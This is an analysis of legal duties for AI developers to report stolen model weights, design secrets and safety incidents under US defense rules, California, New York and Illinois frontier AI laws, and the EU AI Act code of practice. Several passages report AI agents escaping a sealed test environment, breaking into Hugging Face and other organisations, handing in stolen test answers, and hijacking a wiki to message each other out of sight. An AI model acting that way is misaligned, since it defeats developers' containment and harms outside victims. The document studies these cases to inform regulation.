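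The same reasoning applies to internal messages. If an engineer posted restricted military information in a company-wide chat system, that system would be a covered system. An intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would then be reportable, even if the hacker read only about commercial research.

Developers have good reasons to keep defense work separate. Covered systems generally have to meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, which would be expensive to apply to a whole research network. Separation also protects the military's data. But it makes the Pentagon less likely to hear about a stolen recipe, so the contractors that separate defense work most carefully may report the fewest thefts of their own secrets.

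### Which developers have agreed to report

The four 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million each, according to the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025). On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists SpaceX (which includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Meta.

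A defense agreement doesn't prove that a developer has a duty to report. OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction agreement", according to the official notice reproduced by HigherGov. Such agreements are more flexible than standard procurement contracts, and the DFARS clause applies only to procurement contracts, as Inside Government Contracts (2016) pointed out. However, a separate regulation, *§ 236.4 Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, requires the government to include the same reporting duty in every type of agreement that places covered defense information on a contractor's systems.

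OpenAI should therefore have the duty if it holds such information. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because the government redacted many of the documents it released. The award notice names a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, as the contractor. If the research systems belong to another part of the group, OpenAI could argue that the duty doesn't extend to them.

Anthropic has lost most of its defense work. It wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. In late February and early March 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the US District Court for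 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

That court ruled against the government in August. But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September 10 and expected to finish that month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

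The designation keeps Anthropic out of defense contracts but does not itself require the company to report anything. Depending on its agreements, Anthropic may still have reporting duties for covered information from earlier work. Otherwise, the Pentagon has no contractual right to be told about a theft at Anthropic, although the company's training methods are just as useful to a foreign military as they were before the dispute. A reporting duty that depends on contracts can therefore end when a dispute ends the contracts.

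### Companies cleared for classified work

The DFARS clause covers only unclassified systems. A company that holds classified information needs a security clearance for its facilities and must follow the National Industrial Security Program's operating manual, a federal regulation at 32 CFR part 117. Under the manual, a cleared company must report any loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information to the agency overseeing its clearance.

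The manual also requires a cleared company to send the FBI a prompt written report of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations. This duty could matter more for design secrets, because it applies whether or not the spy was after classified information. A cleared company would probably have to report a hidden recorder found in its executive conference room, but it might not have to report a hack if it believed, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, that the hacker was a private individual with no foreign ties. If only a subsidiary is cleared, the duty may not cover the parent company's research offices.

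### The rule for other federal contractors

Contractors for most other federal agencies may soon have a similar reporting duty. The government proposed the current version of the rule in June 2026 as part of a larger overhaul of federal contracting. Contractors would have to report unauthorized access to controlled unclassified information within 72 hours of discovery. The Defense Department's definition also draws on this broad category of sensitive government information.

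Lawyers expect the final rule as early as the end of 2026, and probably before President Trump's term ends (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). An earlier draft set an eight-hour deadline and also covered suspected incidents. Dropping suspected incidents may please contractors, but it makes the rule less useful than the defense clause when nobody can prove that an intruder copied anything.

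Some companies still object. The Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days, and the Chamber of Commerce wants one central place to send reports instead of a different contact at each agency. Contractors also complain that agencies don't always mark controlled information clearly. Unclear marking would make it harder for an AI developer to know which systems the rule covers.

The rule would require more developers to report incidents, including any that sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. It would do little to extend reporting to design secrets, since a commercial training recipe is no more likely to be controlled information at a civilian agency than at the Pentagon.

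### The security framework Congress ordered

Congress has since named design secrets directly in Section 1513 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the annual defense authorization act. The section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The section covers each system's "associated components", including source code, model weights, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". The last phrase describes much of a training recipe, regardless of who paid for the research or whether the government marked the file.

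The framework must cover both the theft of AI systems and the procedures for reporting incidents. It will apply to companies that develop, store or host these systems under any kind of agreement with the department, including other transaction agreements. However, Congress did not say what contractors must report, or how soon. The department could require them to report every theft of a training method, or only incidents that affect its own copy of a model. It must also weigh the security benefits of its requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

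Contractors may wait years for an answer. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, though it requires a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. A companion review of how the department secures its AI systems was due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The department does not appear to have issued the framework yet. Once it does, it must change its contract rules, and Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* says such changes can take two to four years or longer.

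Even a broad version would leave out some of the most valuable secrets. Section 1513 covers systems that the department has acquired, and it is unclear whether paying for access to a model on the developer's servers counts as acquiring it. The recipe for a developer's next model would probably not be covered until the department bought that model, and by then a thief could have been using the recipe for months.

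## State frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. The laws apply based on how much computing power a company uses in training, whether or not it has shareholders, customers or defense contracts. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state and define that term in almost identical words. The definition covers stolen model weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result, and it does not mention design secrets.

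### What California's law covers

SB 53, California's law, has been in force since the start of 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text. The law's threshold of 10^26 training operations counts later fine-tuning, and a company falls under the law as soon as it starts training such a model. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

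- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

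A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

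Suppose a thief copies a developer's model weights in January and uses them in October to plan an attack that injures several people. The developer does not have to report the theft to California in January, because the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when people are injured in October. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers that incident, which it may never do because it cannot see how the thief uses the copy.

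Under SB 53, the theft of a training recipe would not count as a reportable incident even if people were hurt, because the theft provision covers only model weights. The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which excludes code, methods and experiment results. SB 53 mentions trade secrets several times, but only to let developers redact them or to require the state to take care not to reveal them.

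A stolen recipe might count in one indirect way. The law's definition of property includes intangible property, so if a frontier model hacked a developer without human oversight and took a recipe worth more than $1 billion, the loss might be catastrophic harm. But developers report incidents involving their own models, so any duty to report would fall on the developer of the model that stole the recipe, not on the victim. A fall in the victim's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, because the law excludes lost equity value.

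### The 24-hour rule

A legislative committee added the 24-hour deadline for incidents that put people in imminent danger to the bill in July 2025. The developer must report these incidents to an appropriate authority, such as the police. At the time, the bill directed reports to the state attorney general, who might not be the right official to respond to an emergency, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee gave the example of a developer that finds its model has helped someone make a bioweapon. The developer would alert law enforcement first and still have 15 days to file the ordinary report.

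When the committee proposed the 24-hour deadline, SB 53 covered any theft of model weights, so a developer would have had to report within a day any theft that put lives at risk. The final law applies the deadline only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights counts as one only if someone has been hurt. Read literally, SB 53 would not require a developer to report a theft even if it learned that a terrorist group had its weights and planned to use them the next day, though the developer would presumably call the police anyway.

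### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The rewritten New York act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois act both repeat California's four kinds of incident and its 24-hour rule. They differ mainly in the ordinary deadline and in who gets the report.

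| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
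| Annual summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The "reasonable belief" standard should make it harder for a developer to put off its deadline by investigating slowly. It helps little with thefts, though, because a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and the developer must reasonably believe that this has happened too. A developer that is nearly certain someone copied its weights does not have to report the theft if it knows of no one who was killed or injured.

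*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. If so, most developers will probably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere from January. By contrast, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes New York's law as another separate state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

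### How the injury condition got in

Earlier bills in both California and New York would have covered stolen weights before anyone was hurt. The table compares the versions.

| Text | When would stolen weights be reportable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | If the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | 72 hours |
| First RAISE Act (passed June 2025) | If the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
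| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Always | 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | If death or bodily injury resulted | 15 days |
| RAISE Act as rewritten (2026) | If death or bodily injury resulted | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | If death or bodily injury resulted | 72 hours |

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both listed theft, unauthorized access and "escape" of model weights as possible incidents. A developer would have had to judge whether a theft made "critical harm" more likely, which in those bills meant roughly mass casualties or enormous financial damage. The theft could count as an incident before any such harm occurred.

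Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. He asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models. The report recommended a reporting system and gave "near misses" as an example of what such systems uncover in other fields. A theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone is a good example.

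The July draft of SB 53 covered theft more broadly than any other version. It applied to unauthorized access to the weights of any of a large developer's foundation models, including those below the frontier, and did not require harm or a risk of harm.

In a letter, a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The coalition called the definitions vague and contradictory. Its main complaint about incident reporting was that a developer might have to report what other companies did with its models after modifying them, which the developer could not monitor. The coalition also asked for more time to investigate, because a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. The letter's passage on incidents did not mention stolen weights.

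By September the bill covered stolen weights only if they led to death or injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says the requirement that certain kinds of incident "actually result in harm" was among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The opposition's complaint was about other companies' use of a developer's models. The committee does not explain why addressing it required changing the duty to report thefts from the developer's own servers. The same amendments dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

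Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in a letter that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and would stop competition from pushing developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The trade groups still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

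New York's theft provision disappeared for a different reason. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The eventual compromise used much of California's text, including its definition of an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had also proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. The final law therefore requires faster reports than California's, but covers a much narrower set of incidents than the legislators' own bill did.

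SB 53's whistleblower provisions retain a slightly broader definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it causes property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't change what the company must report. One of these employees could go to the attorney general about an unreported theft if they had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

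### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

California's was the only state frontier AI law in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena examined the law's definition of a reportable incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They quickly ruled out three of the four kinds of incident because each requires actual harm, nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. This seems right. The agents did evade OpenAI's control and carry out a cyberattack, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both, but a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm reaches the required scale.

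That leaves deception, which has three conditions. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have met this condition, since they bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might have just used every means available to finish the task, and it was not public in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

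SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so it is also unclear whether the incident meets this condition. The agents escaped their sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which defeated OpenAI's controls but is not obviously deceptive. Handing in stolen answers looks more like deception, but the agents did that after they had escaped, so OpenAI could argue that the deception did not subvert its controls. The state could reply that the test was itself a form of monitoring, and that false results undermined it.

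The second condition is that the behavior occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, because as far as they know nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading is the better one, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by saying it had been testing the model for something dangerous.

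The third condition, which Arnold and Llerena think would be the hardest to satisfy, is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. They point out that most improvements in AI models increase what the models could do in an attack, and that a breach with little financial harm is far from a disaster with dozens of deaths.

That reading may be too generous to OpenAI. The condition concerns risk, so a small loss does not settle whether it was met. Besides showing improved skill, the agents attacked an outside company without being told to, and the developer's containment failed. Those facts make a larger autonomous attack seem more likely. However, "materially increased" requires a baseline, and OpenAI could claim that its internal assessments had already allowed for this. A careful lawyer could advise either way, and a developer that prefers not to report will probably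 choose the reading that does not require it to.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose more incidents than the enacted law does. They would have had to report loss of control that caused any damage to property, and deception even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about future risk, before an investigation. The law makes reporting depend on these conclusions, although reports are meant partly to provide the information needed to reach them. California might have learned little even from a mandatory report, which needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

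### The case for a high bar

The best defense of the current definition begins with the agency that receives the reports, California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It can use a few reports about people who have been hurt, but it might struggle to find the important cases among hundreds of reports of suspicious logins. A death or an injury is also easier to establish than an increase in the risk of catastrophe, which SB 1047 would have required developers to assess within 72 hours. Companies also spend very little complying with a duty that rarely applies.

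The July draft was also flawed because it covered any unauthorized access to weights, so an engineer who opened the wrong folder might have caused a reportable incident. A government record of which developers had lost their weights would also be valuable to spies. The trade groups raised a similar worry that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the risk assessments that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services.

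These are good reasons to require less than the July draft did, but they do not justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report. No theft from a frontier developer's own servers has been confirmed, so a duty to report confirmed copying of weights might have produced no reports so far. It would have been no more burdensome than the current rule.

The injury condition may also make theft cases less clear. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies after a delay in treatment. The developer would have to find out that the criminals used its model, that they used the stolen copy, and that the delay caused the death. By comparison, it is fairly simple to establish that someone copied a file. Arnold and Llerena add that if developers report only incidents with massive damage or loss of life, the government will learn little it doesn't already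 know.

### What happens to a report

Critical safety incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. California's legislature said it exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

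From January 1, 2027, California must instead produce a yearly public report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may be very short. There are so few frontier developers that even a brief description could reveal which one had the incident, and the state must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If the first report lists no stolen weights, readers will not be able to tell whether there were no thefts or whether there were thefts that caused no known injuries.

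Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state. Hugging Face, for example, could have done so. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Reporting an incident to the federal government may not satisfy state law. California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict and is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI. CIRCIA probably doesn't qualify, since Congress wrote it for cyberattacks on infrastructure in general. Illinois also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits.

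California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. "Large" means the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A startup that has trained a frontier model but sold nothing must also report incidents, though it does not face this penalty. The amount is tiny for the biggest developers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $1 million about every eight minutes. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

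### When a promise to report becomes binding

Under SB 53, a developer may have to report stolen weights or design secrets if it committed to doing so in its "frontier AI framework." Every large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or employees and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

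In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI developers' staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) point out that these commitments are legally binding. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident, up to $1 million per violation. If the framework included a promise to tell the federal government about any theft of weights within three days, breaking that promise could therefore be a violation even if nobody was hurt. The same should be true of a promise about training recipes, although a developer might argue that the law covers only the parts of a framework that deal with catastrophic risk. Both readings seem untested.

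The law does not require a developer to make such a promise, and the penalty for breaking one is a reason not to make it. A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication would at least let outsiders notice the change and ask about it. New York's law may produce more specific commitments because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

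SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would take a legal risk if it publicly described stolen weights as secure, as it would if it told investors the same thing.

From 2028, outsiders will have a better chance of discovering when developers break their promises, because Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check, among other things, whether the developer has followed its framework, and describe any material departures. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

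## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on these models. Like California, the EU defines a reportable incident by the harm it causes. But a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the theft of model weights. Signatories have five days to report such a breach, even if nobody has been hurt. There is disagreement over whether the act itself supports that addition.

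### What the act requires

The reporting duty is in Article 55, which applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that Article 55 would bind only about five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

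Article 55 requires these companies to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. They must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

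Article 3(49) covers malfunctions of AI systems and other incidents involving them. They are serious if they cause, "directly or indirectly", at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's. Property damage can count even if it is below $1 billion, and the harm can be indirect. The European Commission (2025) interpreted "directly or indirectly" broadly in draft guidance on Article 73, which sets a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, but that guidance does not cover Article 55. If criminals used stolen weights to knock out a power grid, the developer might have to report a serious incident even if nobody died, but under this definition it would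 have nothing to report until the harm occurred.

A stolen training recipe fits the definition even less well. The theft of a trade secret worth billions might count as serious harm to property, but the harm has to result from an incident or malfunction of an AI system. Tricking a researcher into revealing a password does not cause any AI system to malfunction.

### What the code adds

The Commission published the code in July 2025 as one way for developers to show that they comply with the act. A developer that does not sign must tell the AI Office how it intends to comply instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents, and Meta refused to sign.

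The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a signatory to report if its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below.

| Outcome | Deadline for the first report | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
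| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. A suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough if it is reasonably likely to be correct. The code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

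The first report must include the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. If the developer doesn't yet know some of this, it notes what is missing and files anyway. A root cause analysis can come later. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years.

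This schedule would have shortened OpenAI's month-long delay in the Australian Medicare case. But the code requires a report only to regulators, so the organization that the model broke into might still not be told.

### Do design secrets fit the code's wording?

The five-day deadline applies to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The code's glossary defines (self-)exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. The term therefore covers theft by people as well as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

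The best argument that the code covers design secrets is its phrase "associated assets". The code does not define the phrase, which could reasonably include a developer's training code or a description of a model's architecture. If it does, the developer would have to report the theft of either one within five days, even if the thief never accessed the weights.

A narrower reading is more likely to be right. The glossary is defining exfiltration of model weights, so "associated assets" probably means files that go with the weights, such as the software needed to run them. The code also requires signatories to keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt the copies and limit who can access them, but it has no comparable measures for experiment results or training methods. It is also hard to count the methods for building a model that does not exist yet as an asset "of a model", or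 to count an internal discussion forum, like the one a hacker entered at OpenAI in 2023, as secure storage.

The word "including" could also extend coverage to design secrets, because the glossary treats any list that follows it as a minimum. A break-in that exposed only a training recipe might therefore still be a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the developer's model must have been involved in causing the breach, and in most thefts of design secrets the model plays no part. The model does nothing to cause an ordinary theft of weights either, but the drafters evidently meant to cover that case, since the glossary mentions unauthorized actors.

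Because the code focuses on the model's involvement, it can put the reporting duty on the wrong company. Hacktron used Claude to enter OpenAI employees' accounts. If that incident was serious enough to count, the code would require Anthropic to report it once Anthropic knew of Claude's role, but it probably would not require a report from OpenAI, whose information was exposed.

The AI Office might also learn of a theft from an updated Model Report. Signatories must send the office this report before releasing a model, to justify why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update it if they later have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Theft of the model's weights would often undermine it, because a thief can remove the safeguards that the justification relies on. A stolen training recipe would do so less often, since the theft doesn't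 change the existing model's risks.

This duty applies whether or not the theft was a serious incident. The developer must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

Model Reports must also summarize new architectures and training techniques that materially improve on the state of the art and affect how the developer manages systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore already have an outline of a stolen method, which would help it judge how much the theft matters. Holding these summaries also gives attackers a reason to break into the office.

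### Is the five-day duty binding?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article but doubt that OpenAI had to report even that breach. They point out that it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, violated no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside Article 3(49).

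The Commission disagrees, and its guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta object that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission accepts this, and also that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The text of the act supports Fischer and Presta's doubt. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" by listing four kinds of harm, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. The code does not help the Commission much, because under its glossary the act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the four harms.

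The Commission can reasonably reply that the definition has to be adapted, because it refers to AI systems, meaning products that use a model, while Article 55 deals with the models themselves. It can argue for adapting the definition in light of Article 55's purpose. A developer that has to protect its weights from theft should presumably also have to tell the regulator when the protection fails. This is a good policy argument, but adding a fifth category goes well beyond adapting the other four. A court might be reluctant to uphold a fine for breaking a rule that is not in the act.

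Article 2(8) raises a separate objection, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason, since it happened during a test. The objection is not decisive, because one of the two OpenAI models involved had already been released. Unlike the exemption, the code covers the period before release and expects signatories to manage risks throughout development.

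The exemption could matter more for thefts than for escaped agents, because the weights most worth stealing often belong to unreleased models. The code expressly requires signatories to protect those weights, but if the exemption applies, the act may not require them to report a theft.

Until the Court of Justice rules, a developer that suffers a breach must weigh the stronger legal argument against the regulator's stated intentions. The cautious choice is to report within five days. A recital in the code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal wonders whether this will hold in practice.

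A developer may have good reason to worry that reporting stolen weights could count against it. The code expects signatories to defend their weights against attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If a much weaker attacker got the weights, the report could be evidence that the developer had failed in its separate duty to keep the model secure.

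### The AI Office and OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it has not reported every incident. In September 2026 independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They allege that the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report on the incident, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

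Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote that it had not. But a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters. The incident took place in the spring, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. He said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

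The AI Office also wanted more information about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organizations, both voluntarily gave it documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organizations based in the EU. The requests suggest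 that this information was missing, and a report without such basic facts would have been of limited use to a European regulator.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6, 2026. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

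The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if revenue continued at its third-quarter pace. California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million. When the Commission's powers took effect in August, the unit responsible for using them had a staff of only 36, according to The Next Web.

A case against OpenAI might not settle what developers have to report. Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the act extends that far, because both companies were running tests at the time. Winning on that ground would not require the Commission to prove that the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident, so the dispute over the five-day reporting duty could remain open.

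## Federal demands and bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law written specifically for frontier AI developers. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and ten days later a White House task force told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". That demand has little legal force and seems to concern harm done by models, not theft from developers. Two bills in the House of Representatives would make reporting a legal duty. Both would require developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt, but neither mentions design secrets.

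### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies with frontier models:

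- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives their reports

None of these layers deals with theft. The first is a request that companies ensure their own models don't hack other systems, and the last provides for reports to the company's directors. The terms Mascellino describes include no duty to notify the government, the victims of an incident or the public.

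Trump called the accord "morally binding". It refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

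### A demand without a statute

The administration's tone changed on October 9, after Anthropic told officials about the false visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It also warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (full text in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

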